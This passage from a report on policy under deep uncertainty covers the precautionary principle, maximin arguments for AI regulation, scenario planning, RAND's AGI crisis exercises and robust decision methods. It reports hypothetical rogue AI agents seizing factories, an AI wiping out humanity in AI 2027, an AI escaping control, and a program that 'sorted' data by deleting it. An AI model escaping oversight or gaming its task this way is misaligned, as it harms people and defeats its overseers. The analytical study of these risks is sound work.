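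A minimum standard of evidence also answers the complaint that anyone could stop a technology by imagining a disaster. The philosopher David Resnik would require scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, based for example on precedent, analogy or how well the hypothesis explains what is already known. He distinguishes this from requiring a minimum probability, since people can find a threat plausible and still think it almost impossible. The two are hard to separate in practice because, as Sunstein notes about Gardiner's condition, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made some judgement about its probability.

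### The objection that it adds nothing

Some critics find the Rio version so mild that nobody could disagree with it. Steel answers that governments and companies have often broken it. Historical studies describe many cases in which opponents of regulation argued that the evidence of harm fell short of proof. He also thinks the Rio version limits how governments may decide. If cost-benefit analysis requires probabilities that officials don't have, they must use another method, because otherwise uncertainty would keep them from acting.

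The philosopher Greg Bognar objects more specifically that someone who treats all outcomes as equally likely and maximises expected utility will reach the same decisions as Gardiner in every case that meets Gardiner's conditions, and will also have guidance in all other cases. If so, maximin is unnecessary. But equal weights have the weakness seen in the release decision, where the regulator's choice changed when her staff split one future into several. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this kind of reasoning the "tuxedo fallacy", because it treats the world as if it were a casino with known odds.

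Kaivanto accepts much of this criticism but still thinks the principle is useful. He reads the Rio version as a demand that regulators account for the losses from both possible mistakes, banning something safe and permitting something dangerous. An opposing "innovation principle", which European industry groups have promoted since 2013, asks regulators to assess how their rules affect innovation. Its mild form requires the same calculation. The two principles conflict only in their extreme forms, such as an American think tank's argument that "speculative concerns" should not hold back the benefits of AI.

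In Kaivanto's model, a regulator compares the expected loss from a mistaken ban with the expected loss from a mistaken approval. She should ban the technology if the first is small enough compared with the second, approve it if the first is large enough, and otherwise allow it on a limited scale while monitoring it. His example of this middle course is the regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products for a fixed time under supervision. The width of the middle range depends on how well researchers can distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones. If they can't distinguish them at all, there is no middle range, and she avoids the mistake with the higher expected loss.

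But expected costs depend on probabilities. Suppose a mistaken ban would cost $1 billion and a mistaken approval $100 billion. If the system has a 50% chance of being dangerous, approving it has 100 times the expected cost of banning it. If the chance is 1%, the two expected costs are almost equal (own arithmetic). Kaivanto's version can therefore justify acting without proof, but it doesn't help a regulator who has no idea how likely the danger is.

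### The objection that it is irrational

Some critics say the principle encourages governments to act on public fears instead of science. They add that societies have become safer largely through trial and error with new technologies, which too much caution would prevent.

The usual reply is that regulators and scientists have reason to fear different mistakes. Scientists generally set their tests to avoid false positives, because a false claim in the literature can mislead later research. A regulator may have more to fear from a false negative, which could lead her to approve a poison. Toxicologists already allow for this when they set a limit for people by dividing a dose that seemed acceptable in animal experiments by a safety factor, usually 100. The factor is a cautious assumption they use until they have better data, not a claim that humans are 100 times as sensitive as rats, and they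 need a good deal of science to apply it.

The philosopher Martin Peterson proved in 2006 that two formal versions of the principle contradict other reasonable rules of choice. In one version, an option with a higher chance of catastrophe is always worse, and options with the same chance of catastrophe are equally good. Suppose two policies each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. The first also has a 60% chance of prosperity and a 39% chance of stagnation, and the second has those two figures reversed. Under this version the two policies are equally good, although the first is obviously better.

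Defenders objected that Peterson had assumed complete rankings of outcomes and likelihoods, which people facing deep uncertainty don't have. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the principle still fails without this assumption. He proves similar results for people who can't compare some outcomes or can't say which of two events is more likely.

As Stewart acknowledges, a defender can easily answer the example with two policies by letting other considerations break ties. The remaining conflict is between giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe and accepting that a large enough benefit can justify a tiny increase in risk. Most people accept such trade-offs, as Harsanyi's New Yorker would if he flew to Chicago for a better job. Blackwelder's version of the principle rules them out, though a version that adjusts the precaution to the harm and the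 evidence can allow them.

### The maximin argument for regulating AI

In 2024 the law professor Matthew Tokson applied the principle to AI in the online magazine Lawfare, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that forecasts of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues in four steps:

1. Governments may regulate risks that nobody can quantify precisely.
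2. Advanced AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophe.
3. When a new technology poses such a risk and its costs and benefits are uncertain, governments should choose the policy with the best worst case.
4. Regulation has a better worst case than leaving AI alone or waiting to see what happens.

The first premise is essentially the Rio version of the principle. Tokson supports it with the examples of climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, where governments have acted on rough estimates. He also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's rule against limiting freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs would invalidate much of existing law.

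For the second premise, he cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The AI experts' median in the Persuasion Tournament was lower, at 3%, but that is still enough for the premise, which requires only that the risk be more than trivial.

Tokson also argues that experts can estimate the risk by breaking it into stages. To judge whether anyone will build an AI more capable than humans, they can look at the many tasks at which machines already beat people. Existing failures, such as a program that "sorted" its data by deleting it, can help them judge whether the AI would pursue the wrong goals. For the final stage, they can consider the species that humans have driven to extinction. They then multiply the three probabilities.

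These precedents make the threat credible rather than purely speculative, but they don't narrow the estimates much. If one expert puts each stage at 10% and another puts each at 90%, their overall estimates are 0.1% and 73% (own arithmetic). This argument is also in tension with the third premise, because the better experts can estimate the risk, the less reason there is to use a rule that ignores probabilities.

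The third premise is the weakest. Tokson doesn't include Rawls's condition that choosers must care little about what they give up by following maximin, and many people care a great deal about what AI might do for medicine or incomes. He allows that regulation could be unjustified if its harm to innovation outweighed the harms it prevented, but someone who makes that comparison is no longer using maximin.

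The rule would also commit him to stricter regulation than he supports. He presents SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step in the right direction. (The governor vetoed it two weeks later.) In the release decision described earlier, however, the regulator applying maximin prohibited the model. Justifying a moderate law like SB 1047 requires a less strict rule, such as Sunstein's margin of safety.

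### When removing the worst case is a mistake

Economists often say that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this is wrong when probabilities are missing, because the charge applies only to someone who has probabilities and ignores them. He also rejects the view that people always have probabilities because their choices reveal them. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs may still have no idea what the real dangers are.

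He grants that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually put some limits on a probability, and if they know it is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin can be far too cautious. But he doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10% or 60%.

Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case can be a mistake even when probabilities are unknown. It may impose high costs and risks, give up very large benefits, or create new risks whose probabilities are also unknown. Suppose a technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. A regulator who follows maximin would ban it, but a country that can easily afford to lose $10 million should probably take the chance. A regulator who faces twenty possible catastrophes and spends her whole budget on preventing one may also have nothing left for a lesser disaster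 that is 90% likely.

A long pause in developing more powerful AI could cause all three problems. Governments would have to enforce it, and companies would lose much of what they had invested. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean giving up "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. And a pause could create uncertain risks, for example if less careful developers in countries outside the agreement took the lead. These problems would be much smaller if the pause lasted a few months than if it were indefinite.

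Supporters of unrestricted release can also appeal to a worst case, such as the world failing to stop the next great pandemic because it lacked the best AI. But releasing everything to remove that worst case would run into the same problems. Criminals could use the models to do expensive damage, a disaster could destroy the benefits that release was meant to bring, and publishing the weights of a dangerous model would create a risk that nobody could undo. Sunstein accepts choosing the option with the best possible outcome when the worst outcomes are about equally bad, but in the release decision they differ greatly.

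His test therefore counts against both extremes. He doesn't claim that it gives a formula for the cases in between, where he relies on judgement. When a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if some prove unnecessary.

### Circular A-4

In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget issued Circular A-4, which guides American agencies in weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. Under the circular, when scientific uncertainty is too great to assign probabilities, an agency may present several plausible scenarios without estimating how likely each one is. It should include any information that might help readers judge which is most likely, and consider doing more research before it makes a rule. The circular lists postponing the decision as an option, but notes that delay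 has costs. Sunstein points out that an agency usually can't calculate whether delay is worthwhile, because it lacks the information it would be waiting for.

Farber objects that agencies get no advice on how to construct the scenarios or use them. An agency could describe one future in which an AI system causes enormous damage and another in which it causes none, and be no closer to a decision. He adds that when two models of a hazard give completely different results, the agency should suspect that nobody understands the hazard and that both models may be wrong.

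Farber proposed borrowing the rules for environmental impact statements, which agencies and courts already knew. Under those rules, an agency that lacked important information about a serious harm had to acknowledge the gap, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible evidence and assess the harm by generally accepted methods. It had to include low-probability catastrophes if there was credible scientific evidence for them, which is the kind of minimum evidence threshold that defenders of precaution recommend. Farber would have added a mention of leading methods from decision science, such as taking a weighted average of the best and worst cases or searching for policies that work acceptably in many futures. An agency could choose among these methods but would have to explain its choice.

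The office revised the circular in November 2023, but on 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered it to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text, including the passage on scenarios that Farber had criticised. The same year, the responsible White House council withdrew the environmental rules that Farber had wanted to use as a template.

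## Scenarios and exercises

Circular A-4 lets agencies present scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures. Their writers don't claim that any of them is the likely one. A forecaster might give a 20% chance that an AI system will shut down part of a power grid by 2030, while a scenario writer would describe the shutdown, including what failed first and whom the grid's operators called.

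Scenario planning also differs from maximin, in which a regulator looks only at the most damaging outcome of each option. Scenario planners usually write several contrasting stories, some of them pleasant, because a plan can fail in a good future too. A government that prepared only for AI disasters would be unready for a boom in which AI did much of the work and taxes on wages brought in far less money.

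### From a question to four stories

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, began writing scenarios about nuclear war in the 1950s, when there was no record of such wars to study. The oil company Shell later adapted the method for business planning. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues there described futures in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and raised prices. Arab producers imposed an embargo in October 1973, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. In Wack's account, Shell's managers reacted faster than their rivals because they had already thought about such a shock. This is the method's most famous success, but Wack ran the exercise himself, and nobody can know how Shell would have fared without it.

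Planners usually start from a decision, which they call the focal question. Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare for advanced AI over the next five years. It is considering licences for the largest developers, a team to trace the source of AI-enabled attacks, and manual backups for power, water and hospitals.

The planners then list the forces that could affect the answer, such as the price of computing power, relations between the United States and China, and the quality of AI safeguards. They set aside the forces they can predict fairly well and choose two or more of the rest that are both very uncertain and important to the decision. Here they might choose whether a few companies stay ahead or capable models spread widely, and whether developers can reliably control their systems. Two answers to each question give four combinations, and the planners write a story for each.

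| | Developers keep control | Developers sometimes lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **A few companies stay ahead** | *Utilities*: three firms supply AI to almost everyone, and an outage at one of them stops hospitals and banks | *Close calls*: a leading firm's system escapes, and officials know whom to call |
| **Capable models spread widely** | *Open tools*: AI does what its users ask, and some of them are criminals | *Wildfire*: runaway systems operate from thousands of computers, and nobody knows who started them |

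Finally, the planners test each measure in every story. Licences work well in the top row, where the government has only a few firms to supervise, but in the bottom row many dangerous models belong to people who never applied for one. The tracing team is most valuable in the bottom row, and manual backups are useful in all four stories. The exercise shows that a government relying on licences is betting that AI development will stay concentrated, though it doesn't show which future is coming.

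Larger sets of scenarios work the same way. RAND has published eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China, in "Cold War 2", while centralised development strengthens the United States in "The New '90s". In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale malfunction.

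### Canadian scenarios and AI 2027

Governments have begun to produce their own scenarios. *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the Canadian government's foresight organisation, Policy Horizons Canada, presents four scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions, not as predictions.

In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which advises the prime minister, held a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. The resulting report covers five possible futures up to 2030, according to AI Governance Tracker's *CIGI publishes AI and National Security Scenarios Workshop Summary Report*. In CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organisers urge governments to act immediately on the most challenging futures, partly because these are becoming more plausible. The recommendation therefore rests partly on a judgement of likelihood, but the report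 gives no probabilities for readers to check.

*AI 2027* is a borderline case. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It is a single detailed story, with two endings, about a fictional company that automates its own AI research. In one ending, the company races ahead and its AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and a small group of people keeps control of the AI.

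*AI 2027* presents its story as one plausible path, and its authors' median dates for the most advanced AI were later than 2027. But the early chapters contain dates and figures that people can check like a forecast. When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they judged that measurable progress had run at about two-thirds of the story's pace. This grade helps show how fast AI is improving, but it is little evidence of whether either ending is realistic, because the endings depend on what AI systems will want and how governments will respond. A government that tested its plans only against *AI 2027* would learn nothing about how they would work in a different future.

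### Rehearsing a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, people act out a scenario and make decisions as it unfolds. RAND runs a series of these exercises, called "Day After AGI", because its researchers expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to crises. RAND's Rich Girven reports that by October 2025 the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

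Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Between ten and sixteen players typically act as the president's most senior security advisers, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, the players hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options and recommend a response. In the second, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they have to reconsider.

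*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, with 50 players in all, including former deputy secretaries, serving officials and RAND analysts. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

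The players could not settle on a main response in the first turn because it depended on who had attacked:

- If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess could have ruled out the right response.

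They did find steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Even in this exercise, the players often lacked the means to carry out their decisions. All four groups wanted to shut down the riskiest machines, but they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could shut them down. To decide which infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's broad list of critical sectors. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI, with ideas ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous,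 but neither reached agreement. All four groups thought it would help to set up a private channel to China before any crisis.

The players' wish for faster attribution is weak evidence that attribution matters most, because RAND designed the first turn so that they would not know who the attacker was. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario with a similar problem, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year and an American company claims to have built it already. Girven reports that players wanted a credible way to verify technical claims, but most people would want that in their position.

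The more useful finding is that officials couldn't say how to shut down selected machines. That gap is real whatever one assumes about rogue AI, and it could also matter in an ordinary cyberattack. RAND has since applied the format to biological threats. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

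### Dark speculation

RAND's players discussed a few stories in depth without estimating how likely each was. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) recommends that organisations write such stories continually and put a price on each one. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has studied drug regulation. Doctors who test a new drug mostly know which harms to look for, but nobody has a list of the harms to look for in advanced AI.

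The proposal divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. It then works in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely the catastrophe is in a given period and how much damage it would do.
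3. The agency combines these figures with estimates for catastrophes that have already happened, publishes the results and starts on another story.

Each new story moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

In one of the proposal's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a nerve agent, makes it in someone else's laboratory and spreads it on New York subway trains. About 5,000 people travel in the contaminated carriages before the system closes. Details like these help underwriters, who can't put a price on "AI helps a terrorist". They also show where someone could have prevented the attack, for example by monitoring what people ask the model or who uses the laboratory. Hazard analysis offers more formal ways to trace the steps that lead to harm.

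Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, because a writer who has spent weeks on a frightening story may come to believe it, while an underwriter can read it and decide that it is extremely unlikely.

#### A precedent in terrorism insurance

American insurers already estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set up a programme in which the government shares insurers' losses from major acts of terrorism. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that there have been too few large terrorist attacks for insurers to predict losses from past claims. In every annual data call since 2017, the Treasury has therefore described an imaginary attack and asked insurers what it would cost them. The scenario changes each year (Federal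 Register, 2026).

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack on Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over the town and use malware to disable a large cloud provider. The scenario specifies the damage at three distances from the explosion, the share of workers killed and how many hours it takes to restore each quarter of the cloud service.

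The insurers' estimates total about $14.6 billion, against $1.5 billion for the previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark (own arithmetic from the Federal Insurance Office's figures). Nearly 90% of the Ashburn losses fall under cyber policies. In the Newark scenario, federal money from the Treasury's programme would go only to insurers that companies set up to cover their own risks and to certain foreign insurers, but the Treasury learned that large conventional American insurers would also need it in the Ashburn scenario.

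This precedent supports only half of the proposal. The Treasury asks insurers how much an attack would cost them, which they can work out from their policies, but not how likely the attack is. Carpenter and colleagues' underwriters would have to estimate the likelihood too, with no past cases to guide them, so they would face the same difficulty as people who forecast AI catastrophes.

#### What the model shows

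Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model. Suppose each type *k* of imagined catastrophe happens at random, at an average rate of λₖ times a year, and does average damage of ξₖ. Its expected loss is λₖξₖ a year. An analyst who doesn't take part in the speculation might still think of that type of catastrophe by herself, with probability πₖ. On average, her estimate of the total expected loss then falls short of the speculators' estimate by

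the sum of (1 − πₖ)λₖξₖ over every imagined type.

For example, suppose the underwriters expect an AI-enabled attack on a port once every 200 years, causing $40 billion in damage. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If the other analyst has a one-in-four chance of thinking of such an attack, her estimate leaves out an average of $150 million a year (own arithmetic).

Analysts who rely on history will underestimate how often catastrophes happen, though not necessarily how bad each one is. They will also expect too narrow a range of losses. Speculation helps most in the early rounds, and it helps less if other analysts get better at imagining new dangers on their own.

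This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The model compares the analyst's estimate with the speculators' estimates, not with the true risk, so it can't show that the speculators are right. Suppose the true rate of the port attack is once in 2,000 years, but the underwriters estimate once in 20. They would report an expected loss of $2 billion a year when the true figure was $20 million. Someone who had never thought of the attack, and so counted its expected loss as zero, would be much closer to the truth.

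Carpenter and colleagues recognise this danger, which they call hyperanxiety. An inflated estimate could lead a regulator to delay or ban a useful technology. They hope independent underwriters will become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme, but they assume this in the model and have no data to support it.

Several of the model's other assumptions are also doubtful. Catastrophes in the model don't cluster, although real attackers who discover a weakness may use it repeatedly. The model also leaves out forgetting of imagined events and treats each round of speculation as independent of the last, but in practice writers may keep returning to dangers that resemble familiar ones. Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios, but the port example shows that this depends on the underwriters' accuracy.

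Publishing the stories could also do harm. Criminals might learn from them, and an AI trying to escape human control might use them to choose a method that nobody had described. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories private, although secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates. A long list of imagined disasters might also make the people using it too confident that little else could go wrong.

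### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true, but often makes it seem more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second story can't be more likely than the first, because it requires an additional event. Yet the average answer was 0.47% for the longer story and 0.14% for the shorter one.

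Scenarios quickly become less likely as they get longer. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from those before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening. People who work through a scenario may come to believe in it, even if its planners never claimed it was likely. In his research on forecasters, Tetlock asked experts to consider detailed scenarios for Canada and Japan. Afterwards, some gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this mistake.

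A small set of scenarios can also miss what actually happens. If a decision depends on ten uncertainties with two possible answers each, there are 1,024 combinations, and a two-by-two set covers four of them. Analysts can use computers to generate thousands more, but they still have to choose which uncertainties to include. RAND's designers told players to assume that technology and world politics would be much as they are today, apart from any changes described in the scenario. This kept the exercises short, but they can't show how the players' plans would work after a larger change.

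There is little good evidence that scenario work improves decisions. In a 2013 experiment by the management researchers Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, graduate students who used scenario planning were less swayed by how a problem was worded. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that a company or government will handle a crisis better years later. The Shell story is closer to what a government would want to know, but it is a single case with no comparison. RAND's reports record what players discussed and asked for, but don't measure whether their agencies became better prepared.

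Defenders reply that the purpose is to test plans. Girven describes RAND's aim as "not prediction but preparedness". A fire drill can reveal a locked exit even if the next fire starts in a different room, and the owner can unlock it without knowing how likely a fire is. RAND also intends to repeat Robot Insurgency with added capabilities, such as rapid attribution of the attack, to see which ones help. This would be better evidence than asking players which capabilities they want.

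The reply works best for cheap precautions and for measures that help in many kinds of emergency. Water and power companies could use manual backups after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so a government could justify paying for them even if it thought a robot insurgency very unlikely. Electromagnetic pulse weapons for use against rogue AI would be much harder to justify without some estimate of the chance that anyone will need them.

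## Robust and adaptive strategies

Planners call a strategy robust if it does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, as manual backups did in the four AI stories. But four stories cover only a few of the possible combinations of uncertainties. In Robust Decision Making, a method that RAND researchers developed from the 1990s on, analysts use a computer to test each option in hundreds or thousands of futures and then look for the conditions that make it fail.

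The method grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British fleet needed about two months to get there, and sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict in that time how the fighting would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the model's predictions. With Robust Decision Making, analysts can learn something useful even from a model too crude for prediction, namely which assumptions a plan depends on.

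Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe this as running the analysis backwards. A conventional analyst predicts the future and then looks for the plan that suits it best. Here she starts with a plan and looks for the futures that would defeat it:

1. The people involved in the decision list the uncertainties they can't control, the options open to them, the relations that link both to results (usually a computer model), and their measures of success.
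2. Analysts run every option through many combinations of assumptions.
3. They look for a short description of the futures in which an option fails.
4. They revise the options to cope with those futures and test the new versions.
5. They compare the options that remain, including what each would cost, and either choose one or start again.

### An example: warning time

Suppose an AI developer needs a safeguard that detects people using its models to attack computer networks. It has set a danger threshold, a test score at which it would start to worry. It doesn't know how long after a model reaches that score someone will do serious harm (0, 6, 12, 18 or 24 months) or how long the safeguard will take to build (6, 12 or 18 months), so there are 15 possible futures.

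The company can start building the safeguard when a model reaches the threshold, six months before that, or a year before. It succeeds if the safeguard is ready by the time someone could do harm. The table shows the latest of these three start times that would succeed in each future.

| Warning | 6 months to build | 12 months to build | 18 months to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months early | A year early | None succeeds |
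| 6 months | At threshold | 6 months early | A year early |
| 12 months | At threshold | At threshold | 6 months early |
| 18 months | At threshold | At threshold | At threshold |
| 24 months | At threshold | At threshold | At threshold |

Starting at the threshold succeeds in 9 of the 15 futures. Starting six months earlier succeeds in 12, and starting a year earlier in 14.

In all six failures of the first option, the warning was shorter than the building time. Knowing this is more useful than knowing the number of failures because it suggests other remedies. If the company designed part of the safeguard in advance and so cut six months from every building time, it could wait for the threshold and still succeed in 12 futures.

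With thousands of futures and dozens of uncertainties, nobody could find such a pattern by eye, so analysts use an algorithm that searches for simple ranges containing many failures and few successes. In this example it might find "warning of 6 months or less, and building time of 12 months or more", which covers four of the six failures and no successes. It would miss the exact rule, because that rule compares the two quantities and the algorithm looks at each one separately. If an analyst added the difference between them as a third quantity, the algorithm would find a range covering all six failures, so the search still depends on someone understanding the problem.

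### Why 9 out of 15 is not a probability

Starting at the threshold succeeds in 60% of the 15 futures. That would also be its chance of success if all the futures were equally likely, but the company chose them only to cover the range. Suppose it thought there was a 50% chance of no warning, divided the rest evenly among the other four warning times, and treated the three building times as equally likely. Starting at the threshold would then have a 37.5% chance of success, starting six months earlier 62.5%, and starting a year earlier 83%.

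The count also depends on which warning times the company lists. If it added a warning of 30 months, starting at the threshold would succeed in 12 of 18 futures, or 67%, even with no new evidence about AI.

Whatever the weights are, an earlier start never makes the safeguard late, so the only argument against it is the cost. Starting a year early instead of six months early changes the result in only two futures, one with no warning and a 12-month build and the other with 6 months' warning and an 18-month build. If the extra half-year costs $20 million and a late safeguard would cost $1 billion, the earlier start is worth paying for when those two futures have a combined probability above 2%. The company still has to judge how likely those two futures are, but that is a much narrower question than how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

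### A water plan in 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water in a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on increasing groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and did not account for climate change. RAND began helping the agency test the plan in 2007, as Lempert and colleagues describe.

The analysts ran the plan to 2030 in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water, and how well the agency would meet its targets. The agency counted a case as a failure if the plan and any water shortages together cost at least 20% more than its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases. Three of the six uncertain quantities explained the failures, and only when three changes occurred together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into the ground fell by at least 3%, and climate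 change reduced imports more than expected.

The analysts then tried an adaptive version. The agency would take the same first steps, compare projected supply and demand every five years, and act if the gap passed a preset limit. This cut failures to about 30. Starting with every improvement the agency was considering would have removed almost all failures, but would have been harder to carry out. The agency chose the adaptive plan with early additions to recycling and surplus water storage. This plan failed in 25 cases.

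These results come from a model that assumes the agency will act when the gap passes the limit. A real agency might not act if its customers refuse to pay or a new board wants to wait another five years. Lempert and colleagues, who helped develop the method, say that the analysis won support even from customers who doubted climate change. This is plausible, since a sceptic can accept a plan that becomes expensive only if the rain fails.

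RAND also used the method in 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew the terrorism insurance programme described earlier. The analysts varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs to see whether the programme would save taxpayers money. The two that mattered most were the probability of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the amount Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that it would save money at almost any other level of compensation.

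Congress renewed the programme. The analysts had shown, without predicting what a future Congress would do, that the official conclusion depended on an assumption many people found unrealistic. They still needed a starting estimate for the chance of an attack, so they took one from a firm that advises insurers and then varied it.

### Signposts and pathways

The water agency's five-yearly check is a signpost, an observation chosen in advance that triggers a change of plan. To choose signposts, planners can identify the assumptions that must hold for the plan to work, and ask which might fail during its lifetime. They can then try to keep each of those assumptions true, prepare for its failure, and decide what they would see first if it began to fail. RAND developed this approach for the US Army after the Cold War.

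Adaptive pathways extend this to a sequence of actions. Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and her colleagues published the best-known version in 2013. Each action has an expiry condition, beyond which it no longer meets its goal. Planners draw the actions as lines on a chart that resembles an underground railway map. Stations mark where planners can switch to another action, and some lines end where there is no other action to switch to.

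For example, a coastal town could raise its dyke, which would protect it until the sea had risen by 50 cm. It could then switch to a storm barrier, which would take 15 years to build. If the sea is rising by 1 cm a year, the town must start on the barrier when the rise reaches 35 cm. At 2 cm a year, it must start at 20 cm. If the town waits until the dyke no longer works, it will lack adequate protection for 15 years. It should also keep houses off the barrier site from the beginning, because otherwise it may be unable to switch.

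A government could plan for AI in the same way. A licensing scheme would reach its expiry condition when dangerous models spread beyond a few firms. One signpost might be the cost of training a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack. The government would start recruiting a team to trace attacks in advance, then expand it when the cost fell below a set figure. A developer's promise to strengthen its safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability also relies on a signpost.

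Finding a signpost that gives enough warning is harder for AI than for the sea. Tide gauges are public and the sea rises slowly, whereas a company or an army may keep a new AI capability secret until using it. A very sensitive signpost will cause false alarms, and officials may start to ignore it. If no signpost gives enough warning, the government has to prepare before it sees any sign of the hazard, as the developer did by starting a year early.

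### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. In a 2012 study, the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, used Robust Decision Making to test the river's management in 23,508 futures. The three downstream states were in trouble when the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year, but only if there was also an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot.)

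The study also tested adaptive plans. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of the two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, and the flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set trigger levels, the manager started the next measure on a list that included conservation, recycling and desalination. Later research showed that the choice of trigger levels could matter. In one simulated future, a trigger that started the measures sooner kept Lake Mead above 1,000 feet, the level the planners wanted to protect.

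The agency has since used similar methods to prepare for 2026, when the river's operating rules expire. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes robustness analysis, which measures how well an option meets its goals across a broad range of river flows, from vulnerability analysis, which identifies the flows in which the option is likely to fail. In explaining why it didn't base its analysis on risk estimates, the Bureau notes that a plan may be needlessly expensive or austere if the future turns out better than planners assumed.

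The analysts simulated each option with 400 sequences of river flow, according to RiverWare (2026), whose software runs the river model. *A new lens on the Colorado River* (Maven's Notebook, 2025) explains that they assembled the sequences to find the conditions that lead to bad results, not to predict the river. So if an option failed in 100 of the 400 sequences, that would not mean it had a 25% chance of failing, for the same reason that 9 out of 15 wasn't a probability.

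The Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), published in July, calls the 2007 rules "not robust enough" and warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water deliveries might not stabilise the reservoirs, so there may be no strategy that copes with every future.

The seven states had also failed to agree on new long-term rules after four years of talks. The government had intended the rules to last about 20 years, but it now proposes a ten-year framework for 2027 to 2036 that officials could adjust as the river changes or if the states reach a deal. Robust Decision Making may help people agree on a decision without first agreeing on a forecast, as its advocates say, but the states also disagree about who should give up water, and more simulations won't settle that.

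### Info-gap theory

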